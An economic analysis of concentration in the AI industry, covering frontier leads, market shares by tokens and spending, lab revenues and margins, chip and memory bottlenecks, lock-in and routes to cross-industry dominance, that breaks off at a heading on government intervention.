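| Measured or suggested lead | Length | Capital must double every |
|---|---|---|
| Median time at the top of Epoch's index since GPT-4 | 7 weeks | 6 days |
| Over Kimi K3.1 Pro, by Raschka's estimate | 93 days | 11 days |
| Over open-weight models, by Epoch's average | 4 months | 2 weeks |
| Over open-weight models, at the top of AISI's range | 7 months | 25 days |
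| Over Chinese models, as Tom's Hardware conjectures | 9 months | 1 month |
| GPT-4's time at the top | 352 days | 41 days |

At Davidson's rate of one doubling a year, a company with a four-month lead would turn its $1 trillion into $1.26 trillion, or 0.3 percent of the world's capital, before the follower caught up. Even GPT-4's lead would have allowed only one doubling.

The leads in the table come from a period when people still did most AI research, so a company that automated its research first might have a longer lead than these.

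## How concentrated is the market for AI models?

A provider whose best model is only weeks ahead can still win most of the customers, because price, habit or a good coding tool may matter more to them than benchmark rank. The leaders' measured share depends on whether one counts tokens (the small units of text providers use to measure usage), dollars or firms.

### Tokens and dollars

On OpenRouter, developers can send each request to whichever model they like. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI processed 62 percent of the tokens there in January 2026 and 23 percent in July. Their share fell even though they processed almost three times as many tokens in July as in January, because the total grew nearly eightfold. Most of the growth came from open-weight models, which had about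 a third of the tokens in late 2025, according to *State of AI*, and 69 percent in a June 2026 snapshot by the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz.

Counting tokens gives a cheap model as much weight as an expensive one. Between May and September 2025, Nagle and Yue found that closed models had about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter but nearly 96 percent of the revenue, MIT Sloan reports. Closed models cost about six times as much, according to Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, and that accounts for the difference:

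0.80 × 6 / (0.80 × 6 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.96

The software company Vercel has newer figures on spending from its AI Gateway, which also passes requests to many models. In July 2026, open-weight developers had 36 percent of the tokens on the gateway but only 8.6 percent of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Anthropic had 30 percent of the tokens and 65 percent of the spending, because its tokens cost 4.4 times as much as everyone else's.

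The HHI for the same month depends heavily on whether shares are measured by tokens or spending. By tokens, Anthropic had 29.8 percent, DeepSeek about 25, OpenAI 12.8 and Google 10.7, and no other company had more than Google. That puts the index between about 1,800 and 2,000, as in a market with about five equal companies. By spending, Anthropic's 65.1 percent share alone contributes 65.1² = 4,238, so the market was as concentrated as one with fewer than two and a half equal companies.

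Open-weight models kept gaining share, reaching a record 62 percent of the gateway's tokens on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). In July, their tokens cost about a sixth as much as other tokens. At that ratio, 62 percent of the tokens would account for about 21 percent of the spending.

Neither marketplace represents the whole industry. OpenRouter handles about 1 percent of the world's spending on inference, and it attracts developers who like to switch between models. Vercel values every request at the list price, so its figures don't reflect discounts. Both marketplaces leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

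### What the Ramp figures count

Press reports often cite the AI index from Ramp, which businesses use to pay by card or invoice. The index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any that paid for an AI product during the month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). A firm with a single cheap subscription therefore counts as much as one that spends millions. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of the companies in the index paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI. These figures can't show which company sold more AI to businesses, although *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (The Decoder, 2026) opens by concluding from them that Anthropic did. The article itself explains this limitation further down.

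The latest figures are for October. Anthropic had reached 44.8 percent of firms and OpenAI 40.6 percent, as Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI business, was far behind with 6.3 percent, but it had gained 2.2 points in a month. Only 56.8 percent of firms paid for any AI at all, so at least

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent

must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. That is half of all the firms that paid for AI. Because the shares overlap, they can't go into an HHI, but the overlap suggests that many of Anthropic's customers already have another supplier.

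A count of firms also doesn't show how much each one spends. In Ramp's data, the top 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median firm in that group spends $10,200 per employee each month, compared with about $16 for the median firm overall. Ramp's customers are also unusually likely to use AI. In September, 55.9 percent of them paid for it, while 19.8 percent of American businesses told the Census Bureau in the spring that they had used AI in the previous two weeks.

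### A falling index

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) contains the longest series of HHI figures for AI models. In that series, the market became much less concentrated over three years.

| Period | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 2,650 | 3.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
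| First quarter of 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's decline explains all of the fall in the index. Its share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, which lowered the index by 3,069 points, while the growth of other companies raised it by about 600. DeepSeek's share grew from zero to 13 percent in 18 months.

Du had no data on each company's sales, so the market shares are estimated from proxies. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" and so sees less need for antitrust action, but that label relies on an old threshold of 2,500. Under the current threshold of 1,800, the market was still highly concentrated. The series also ends before the surge in open-weight models on Vercel. Since then, an index based on tokens has probably fallen relative to one based on revenue, because cheap models have spread tokens among more developers while a few still receive most of the money.

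### Did prices fall at the frontier?

The price of a given level of capability has fallen steeply. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens in March 2023. In February 2025 Google was selling Gemini 2.0 Flash, which beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks, for $0.10, one three-hundredth of that price.

The best models available have not clearly become cheaper. Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market, but finds almost no trend among flagship models. This is partly because Du counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship that became much cheaper would drop out of the group.

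Taboga's list prices avoid this problem, because they compare the leading models at two dates, whatever they cost.

| Price per million output tokens | January 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | $15 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | $50 (Fable 5) |
| Leading Chinese newcomer | $2.19 (DeepSeek R1) | $15 (Kimi K3) |

OpenAI's price halved while Anthropic's more than tripled. The change in the last row may matter most for the commodity argument. DeepSeek had entered the market at a small fraction of the leaders' prices, but Moonshot charged half as much as OpenAI for Kimi K3. The actual saving is smaller because Kimi K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer. Running the whole Intelligence Index cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29 percent less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot also had no reason to start a price war, because it lacked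 the computing capacity to serve new subscribers and had to stop accepting them for a while.

OpenAI did start one in the autumn. By early October it had cut the price of Luna, its smallest model, by more than 80 percent, according to Tunguz's *A Change in AI Strategy* (2026). Later that month it released GPT-6.1 Terra for high-volume tasks such as invoice processing, at half the price of two of its other models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Jin writes in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to gain market share. In Ramp's data, the average token price had fallen 41 percent since July by the time Tunguz wrote, and Kharazian reports a 21 percent drop over the latest month. Tunguz suggests that AI models have now become commodities.

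But an average price can fall without anyone cutting a price. Suppose a company buys 10 million tokens from a model that costs $10 per million and 10 million from one that costs $1 per million, for an average of $5.50. If it then buys another 20 million from the cheaper model, the average falls to $3.25, also a drop of 41 percent, even though neither price has changed and the company is spending more than before.

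The average price on Vercel's gateway fell 13.6 percent in July because customers shifted to cheaper models. It would have stayed flat if they had kept using the same mix. OpenAI's average fell 42 percent in a month, largely because 85 percent of its additional tokens came from its cheapest model, GPT-5-Nano. The price war has since lowered the prices of individual models, so the autumn figures probably reflect both these cuts and the shift to cheaper models.

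The price cuts with published figures are for cheaper models, and Vercel says price competition is happening "in the part of the market with the least money in it." The share of spending that went to the most capable models (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) rose from 67.7 percent in September to 69.5 percent in October, during the price war. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had raised its prices by up to 92 percent with GPT-5.5, then the best model on the Intelligence Index.

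### Revenue and the size of the economy

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which describes the company's amended filing for its stock market listing. OpenAI's was about $10 billion. At that rate, the two companies together would earn

($16.96 billion + $10 billion) × 4 = $108 billion a year

or 0.36 percent of a US GDP of about $30 trillion. OpenAI was growing quickly during the quarter. It told investors that its annual rate had reached about $50 billion by the end of September, and another report put it at $70 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Even with the higher figure, the two companies' revenue is less than half a percent of GDP. Their share of the economy is smaller still, because GDP counts only the value that a company adds to what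 it buys, and both buy enormous amounts of computing. More than a quarter of Anthropic's sales are also outside the US.

The two revenues are not quite comparable. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Russian article *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Almost half of Anthropic's sales go through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent 19 percent of its revenue on sales, marketing and distribution, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). If that percentage held in the third quarter, subtracting all of that spending would leave $13.7 billion, so Anthropic would probably still be ahead of OpenAI.

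In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, almost three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion, according to the reported figures in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. OpenAI lost first place within a year.

If Anthropic kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, as it did in the third quarter, it would take two and a half years to reach the $3 trillion a year that Amodei imagines for a single company. But its growth had slowed from 144 percent the quarter before, and in October its token sales to Ramp's customers rose by only 0.5 percent. At that monthly rate, it would take 63 years. Neither rate is a good basis for a forecast, because the first comes from a single quarter of rapidly slowing growth and the second from one month in one sample of American businesses. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code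 and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation.

### What do the providers keep?

Anthropic's filing allows a rough test of its market power. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on computing for paying customers, as Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, was therefore

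1 − 2.4 / 16.3 = 85 percent

so customers paid nearly seven times what their answers cost to compute. Baker had spoken of 90 percent margins in a world of two or three dominant laboratories, and Anthropic was already close to that.

Anthropic's gross margin rose from 12 percent to 85 percent in a year, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic's Gross Margin Rocketed to 85% From 12% in a Year* (2026). In a market for interchangeable products, competitors would have forced Anthropic to pass most of this improvement on to its customers. Anthropic kept the money instead, which is strong evidence of market power.

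But Anthropic has to keep spending on new models to keep this power. According to OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026), models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of the company's third-quarter revenue. Ordinary software companies can sell a product for years after developing it, so their gross margins are a better guide to their eventual profits than Anthropic's is. OnlyCFO calculates that Anthropic's gross margin would drop to about 55 percent if half of its research spending counted as a cost of serving customers, and to about 26 percent if all of it did. After all operating costs, including sales and administration, Anthropic lost about four cents on each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year.

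Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months is much less informative. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that $72.4 billion of the loss came mostly from loans that investors can exchange for shares. These loans become more valuable when Anthropic does, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss, so the reported loss grew because investors expected larger profits.

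OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, and by its own adjusted measure it spent $2.09 for every dollar it took in. These figures don't separate the cost of answering customers from the cost of research, so OpenAI might still have a high margin on each paid answer. Only 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, and OpenAI pays to serve the rest.

Customer lock-in doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's high prices. Changing models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code. The export restrictions kept Fable 5 off the gateway for three weeks. When it came back on 1 July, its use immediately returned to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it that month were new to it. The old customers had found alternatives, and others wanted the model enough to pay for it. Leaving is harder for a company that has built its working routines around Claude Code, with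 its own settings, permissions and links to other software. Even so, Taboga reports that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Anthropic's largest customers also have bargaining power. According to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, five of them provided roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. Meta and Microsoft, which have spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models, have been pushing their staff towards in-house tools. Other customers were apparently using Claude to catch up with Anthropic. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules, whom it cut off in August, and OnlyCFO believes that they were mainly companies distilling its models. Six percent of nine months'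 revenue would be about $2 billion.

Scarce computing power also supports today's margins. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, though it can cancel some of the contracts. If demand grew more slowly than it expects, it would still have to pay for much of that capacity. Serving one more customer would then add very little to its costs, so it would have a strong reason to cut prices.

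### Commodity, oligopoly or emerging monopoly?

A large market share doesn't by itself give a company power over prices. DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed nearly a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in July, more than any other model, at about a sixteenth of the average price. If DeepSeek tried to charge much more, customers could switch to another cheap model. Anthropic's models together processed a somewhat larger share than DeepSeek's, and Anthropic could charge far more because many customers saw no good substitute.

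Prices, margins and changes of leader are better evidence when considered together.

| | Commodity | Oligopoly | Emerging monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of the best models** | Falls along with the cost of running them | Stays well above that cost, but rivals limit it | Holds or rises as costs fall, whatever rivals charge |
| **Margins** | Thin even before research costs | High before research costs, modest after them | High and rising even after research costs |
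| **Leading company** | Changes often, and makes little difference to prices | Changes among a few companies | Stays the same while its share grows |

AI is now close to a commodity for routine work. Prices are low and still falling, and customers switch providers quickly. On Vercel's gateway, Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40 percent in April to 11 percent in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1 percent to a quarter.

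The market for the most advanced work resembles an oligopoly. Prices are far above the cost of running the models, but the leading companies spend most of the difference, or more, on developing new ones. Investors seem to have treated the two kinds of work as separate markets. In the two days around the release of Kimi K3, shares in Zhipu fell 35 percent and those in MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, fell 17 percent. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5 and 2 percent. Taboga cautions that company earnings and the conflict between the US and Iran also moved prices on those days, and that the futures may trade too thinly to be reliable.

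The best evidence for an emerging monopoly is in coding. Anthropic received more than 80 percent of spending on coding agents through Vercel's gateway in July, and engineering teams account for 72 percent of the AI spending that Ramp can assign to a department. A company that kept such a share of the most valuable use of AI would not need to lead in other uses to dominate the market. But daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has risen tenfold since early August, and in October OpenAI's token sales to Ramp's customers grew faster than Anthropic's.

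Anthropic looked most like an emerging monopolist in the second quarter, when its revenue more than doubled and it made an operating profit of $974 million. But in the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million, and OpenAI's revenue grew at least as fast as Anthropic's.

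## If models become a commodity, who else could hold the power?

Between May and November 2026, the price of tokens fell by nearly 60 percent, but the chips that produce them became more expensive to rent. Customers renewing long-term rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, and rents for the newer B300 had risen by more than 60 percent since its launch. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) takes these figures from Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but Semafor had reported a similar rise in the spring.

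Cheap models can make the companies that supply model makers richer. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of AI when the price is P dollars. Each unit needs one unit of computing, and there are no other costs. One company sells all the computing and another owns the only AI model. The computing company maximizes its profit by charging $50 per unit, and the model company then maximizes its own by charging customers $75. Customers buy 25 units, so the computing company earns $1,250 and the model company earns $625.

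Now suppose that many companies offer equally good models. Competition pushes the price of AI down to the $50 that the computing costs. Customers buy 50 units, and the computing company earns

50 × $50 = $2,500

The model companies earn nothing, while the computing company's profit doubles. Economists call the earlier situation, in which two monopolists each add a margin, *double marginalisation*. Commodity models therefore spread power only if the rest of the AI stack is competitive too.

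### How concentrated are the inputs?

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the layers of the stack by calculating an HHI for each of them.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest together) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three largest together) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 |
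| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the smallest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make all the high-bandwidth memory. If the largest has 57 percent of the market, the other two must have about 22 and 21 percent:

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

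In packaging, TSMC's 90 percent share alone gives an HHI of 8,100. Akimitsu leaves out small companies that a source reports only as a group, so the HHI figures are lower limits. If a single rival did all the remaining packaging, the HHI would be 8,200. Akimitsu gives no HHI for electricity because the bottleneck there is the wait for a grid connection, which is typically about five years for a new American power plant.

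The rise from models to inputs looks steeper than it would if Akimitsu had measured every layer the same way. The figure for models comes from token use on OpenRouter on one day in July 2026, and spending gives a different result. Menlo Ventures estimated that by the end of 2025 Anthropic had 40 percent of the enterprise market, OpenAI 27 and Google 21, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). Those three shares give an HHI of at least

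40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770

and Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway gives one slightly above that of high-bandwidth memory. The mineral figures also count countries, while the others count companies. Counted by country, the development of frontier models has an HHI of about 5,500, not far below the 6,241 for cobalt refining. The cloud figure uses revenue in place of installed computing power, and several of the chip figures are analysts' estimates. But no choice of measure would produce a second maker of ASML's machines.

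Akimitsu argues that the danger from these bottlenecks is losing the supply, not paying more for it. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ percent. Suppose gallium is 0.1 percent of the cost of a chip. If its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only 0.9 percent more, but a chipmaker with no gallium couldn't make the chip. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the US in 2024.

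This reasoning fits minerals better than chips. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. A 10 percent rise in server prices would raise that cost by 6 percent, so a company that dominates AI chips can do a lot of damage just by charging more.

Power over inputs can also last much longer than a lead in AI models, since a follower needs only months to match an older frontier model. Most of the mineral bottlenecks result from where companies built refineries rather than where the ore is. China has 32 percent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 percent of the world's graphite. Other countries could build refineries, but that takes years, and an established producer can cut its prices until a newcomer gives up. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

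None of these suppliers controls the chain alone. TSMC needs ASML's machines, and Nvidia needs TSMC's packaging and memory from the three companies. Each could halt AI production but would lose its own customers by doing so.

### Nvidia's sales and investments

Akimitsu puts the market share of the leading AI chip supplier, Nvidia, at about 86 percent. In the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a net profit of $65.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That profit was 2.4 times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in roughly the same months. Nvidia's gross margin of 74.8 percent means customers paid about four times what the products cost to make.

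Nvidia's competitors are growing but are still much smaller. AMD's latest quarterly data-centre revenue was $8.55 billion and Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion, according to *NVIDIA's AI Cloud Revenues Nearly Triple* (Bhagat, 2026). Together, these are less than a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The more serious threat may come from Nvidia's customers. Google and Microsoft have designed AI chips, and Google also rents its chips to other companies.

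Nvidia has also been reserving inputs that its competitors need. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the latest increase came mainly from long-term contracts for memory. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, so these contracts could leave less for other chipmakers. But they would be very expensive for Nvidia if demand for its chips fell.

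Nvidia has put much of its profit into the businesses that use its chips. By September it held shares worth $99 billion, fourteen times as much as a year earlier (Dina, *Nvidia equity investments hit $99bn in two years*, 2026). Its investments include OpenAI, Anthropic, Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral, as well as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power (The Straits Times, *Nvidia's web of AI bets*). It promised to buy up to $6.3 billion of computing capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. It has also guaranteed up to $118 billion of other companies' obligations, of which up to $105 billion is for a single site in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space.

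Critics call this *circular financing*. A chipmaker invests in an AI company, which uses the money to buy the investor's chips, as Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) explains. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion and the AI company spends all of it on Nvidia's products. At a gross margin of 74.8 percent, they cost Nvidia

$10 billion × (1 − 0.748) = $2.5 billion

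to make, so Nvidia seems to have bought its stake at a quarter of the price. But the discount is real only if Nvidia had chips to spare. In a shortage, it could have sold the same chips to someone else for $10 billion in cash.

These investments could make the market for AI models less concentrated. Nvidia has put money into several rival laboratories, and a chipmaker gains when they compete, as the computing company did in the example. A chipmaker would be in a weaker position if one laboratory bought most of the world's chips and could bargain over their price. But the investments are also dangerous because so many companies now depend on each other's success. Debt, guarantees and future leases for AI infrastructure could exceed $3 trillion, according to a Federal Reserve report described in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). In a crash, the largest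 companies might survive and buy the rest.

Owning shares in an AI company doesn't necessarily bring control of it. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, but its shares carry no votes, its stake can't exceed 12 percent and it has no seat on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's influence comes more from its contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Three cloud companies handle almost half of Anthropic's sales, and Reuters calculates in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that in 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar they took in for Anthropic. They also sell AI models of their own, and Anthropic admits in its filing that such conflicts of interest could reduce its access to computing power.

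When chips are scarce, a supplier can also decide which companies can grow. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?* reports that US Justice Department investigators have looked into whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. They have not accused the company of breaking the law.

In September 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share more than three million open-weight models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promised that users wouldn't need Nvidia chips, but The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) cites commenters who point out that Nvidia could still make the models run fastest on its own hardware. In that case, replacing expensive models with free ones might make developers more dependent on Nvidia.

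### From models to products

AI laboratories don't have to accept thin profits on their models. Narayanan and Kapur think a monopoly at the frontier is unlikely, and expect laboratories to make their money from applications instead. They doubt that volume alone could pay for the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that companies may invest in AI infrastructure. To earn back $4 trillion in five years at a net margin of 5 percent, the industry would need yearly revenue of

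($4 trillion / 5) / 0.05 = $16 trillion

and twice that for $8 trillion, which is about a quarter of world GDP. Business software is a more attractive model, because its sellers have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades.

The first step is to sell products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. Laboratories can then build AI into a customer's records and send engineers to redesign how the customer works. The most ambitious step is to sell "digital workers", AI agents that do a whole job. Narayanan and Kapur suggest that Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026, may be the first major product designed this way. If such an agent works with every team in a company, it picks up knowledge that nobody has written down, and may become an employee that "effectively cannot be fired". The seller could then compete for everything companies spend on labour, which is far more than they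 spend on software.

A customer who would lose money by leaving can be charged more. Over the period for which it expects to use the product, the most it will pay each year is

rival's price + cost of switching / number of years

If switching AI providers would cost a bank $6 million and the bank plans three years ahead, its current provider can charge $2 million a year more than an equally good competitor. The cost may include moving stored conversations, rebuilding automated tasks, and retraining staff who have forgotten how to work without the product. Providers may give up much of this future profit in discounts to win the bank's business, but the bank would still end up dependent on one of them.

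Narayanan and Kapur list several reasons why lock-in could remain weak. Much of the data that AI needs is in software from companies such as Salesforce and SAP, which have little reason to share it. Large customers can insist on contracts that let them take their data elsewhere. Microsoft and Google can add AI to office software that companies already pay for, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade companies to take on a new expense. OpenAI tried to create an app store for ChatGPT and failed. Many customers also pay more than one provider, as Ramp's figures showed.

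### When a supplier becomes a competitor

A laboratory that sells applications competes with companies that have built applications on its models. It can refuse to supply those companies, or it can give its own products better access. According to Brookings, Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build a competing product, while Google's and OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using their models to develop competing models. In 2025, Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf when OpenAI was about to buy it. At the time, Anthropic was starting to sell Claude Code to the same kind of customers.

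Cursor, a program that helps developers write software, is a more recent case. It became popular partly because users could choose among models from different laboratories, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI supplied Cursor with models while selling their own coding tools. In August 2026, SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company for $60 billion. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. It said that Musk's companies had broken earlier contracts and that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms.

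Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of Cursor's traffic, and users could still reach them with their own OpenAI accounts or through other clouds. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power for Claude. Cursor had also trained its own coding model, starting from open weights, according to the blog post *the app layer is a trap*.

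Refusing to supply a company therefore does it little harm while other laboratories offer similar models. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all refused, an application company could still use open-weight models, but these would be months behind the models of the laboratories it was competing with. Even when few customers use open-weight models, their availability limits how badly a closed laboratory can treat the rest.

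Cursor kept its access to good models, but it is no longer the neutral tool some developers wanted, because it now belongs to a company with its own AI models. If companies like this buy more application companies, customers could in principle have plenty of models to choose from, but each good product could still favour its owner's model.

### Keeping the best model

A laboratory could also keep its best model for its own products and sell everyone else an older one. Alex Kantrowitz, in Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, argues that whether to sell the best model depends on the competition. A laboratory with a long lead and at most one serious rival should sell its model at a high price. If several laboratories are tied, the model earns little, so they should sell products. A laboratory slightly ahead of several rivals may do best to withhold the model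 and use it to build products they can't yet match. In the summer of 2026, Kantrowitz thought OpenAI and Anthropic were in this last position.

The main cost is lost sales. In 2025, customers who paid by use provided about $3.8 billion of Anthropic's $4.6 billion in revenue, or 83 percent. In the third quarter of 2026, models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of its revenue, which was running at $68 billion a year. If both proportions still hold, withholding new models would put at risk about

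0.83 × 0.80 × $68 billion = $45 billion a year

The actual loss would be smaller, because some customers would settle for an older model and some of this revenue may come from Anthropic's own products. But Anthropic lost money in the third quarter even with these sales, and it has enormous computing bills.

Kantrowitz's argument also has a problem with timing. A laboratory with a narrow lead gives up less revenue by withholding a model, because competitors' models limit what it could charge. But it also has little time to use the model. If rivals will catch up in seven weeks, the laboratory can do little more than improve its existing products. Withholding works best if customers who join during those weeks find it hard to leave afterwards.

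In Davidson's scenario, a company with a long lead keeps its best AI for itself because it fears copying and wants to control production. Kantrowitz, who assumes that a laboratory wants to make the most money from its lead, would expect the company to sell the AI at a high price. Laboratories have also held models back for safety reasons, which can give them the same advantage even if they don't want it.

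OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly rejected the idea, saying he wanted to put AI "in everyone's hands" and calling the concentration of power with AI terrifying. His statements would make a reversal embarrassing, but they don't bind OpenAI, let alone its competitors. A lab could also sell a weaker version of its best model under the same name, and outsiders would find this hard to detect.

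### What could a one-year head start achieve?

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, a lab that is one year ahead has AI that can complete tasks eight times as long as its competitors' AI can. That might be enough to build much better legal, financial or design software, but the lab would still have to win customers.

Suppose companies in an industry sign three-year contracts and a third of them come up for renewal each year. If the laboratory wins half the renewals during its head start, it takes

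1/3 × 1/2 = 17 percent

of the industry. Even if it won every renewal, it would have only a third when its competitors caught up. The result is very different if the laboratory stays a year ahead, because after three years every contract has come up for renewal. It could then have half the market in the first case and all of it in the second.

Claude Code gives some idea of how quickly an AI laboratory can gain share in a new market. Anthropic launched it in February 2025, and by early 2026 it had roughly a quarter of the market for AI coding tools. That estimate is based on CB Insights figures, cited by Brookings, which show Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor with about equal shares and over 70 percent between them. A laboratory with a one-year lead in AI, which Anthropic didn't have, might grow faster. But coding is an unusually easy market for an AI laboratory to enter, because its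 own staff are expert users and customers can test the results by running the code.

An AI company would face more obstacles in other industries. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted when they sold off software shares in February 2026, because most law and financial firms wouldn't write their most important software themselves and would still want an outside company to check it. An AI company would need licences and capital to run a bank, and factories to make cars. At Davidson's initial rate of one doubling a year, a company that began with $1 trillion of self-reproducing machines would own $2 trillion after its one-year head start, or half a percent of the world's physical capital.

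A one-year head start could therefore make a laboratory a major competitor in several kinds of software and office work, but wouldn't give it most of the economy. The exception is a laboratory that uses the year to speed up its own AI research and finishes with a larger lead.

### Which routes lead to power over many industries?

ASML, TSMC and the memory makers can earn very high profits, and almost every industry that uses AI depends on them. But they sell to chipmakers or equipment buyers and have no means of running a hospital or a bank, so their power is mostly the ability to stop production. Nvidia has broader power because it can influence which AI companies get chips and money. But it still needs those companies to find customers, and if it started its own large cloud business, it would be competing with its biggest buyers.

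A successful coding tool, or any other single application, gives a laboratory high profits in one industry, but digital workers could give it power over many. If thousands of companies in different industries relied on one laboratory's digital workers and couldn't easily replace them, the laboratory could raise prices for all of them. It could also see how each industry works and decide which ones to enter itself. A laboratory that withheld its best model from customers could gain even more power, but only if it stayed well ahead for years.

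A company could also gain broad power by being strong in several layers without a monopoly in any of them. Google comes closest. It designs AI chips, runs one of the largest clouds, develops frontier models and sells office software that it can add those models to. It also owns part of Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and resells its models. Google could accept thin profits on models for years and make its money elsewhere, which OpenAI and Anthropic would find much harder. But it has large competitors in each of these businesses, and Menlo estimated that it had only about a fifth of the enterprise market for AI models.

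## Could a government stop a dominant AI company in time?

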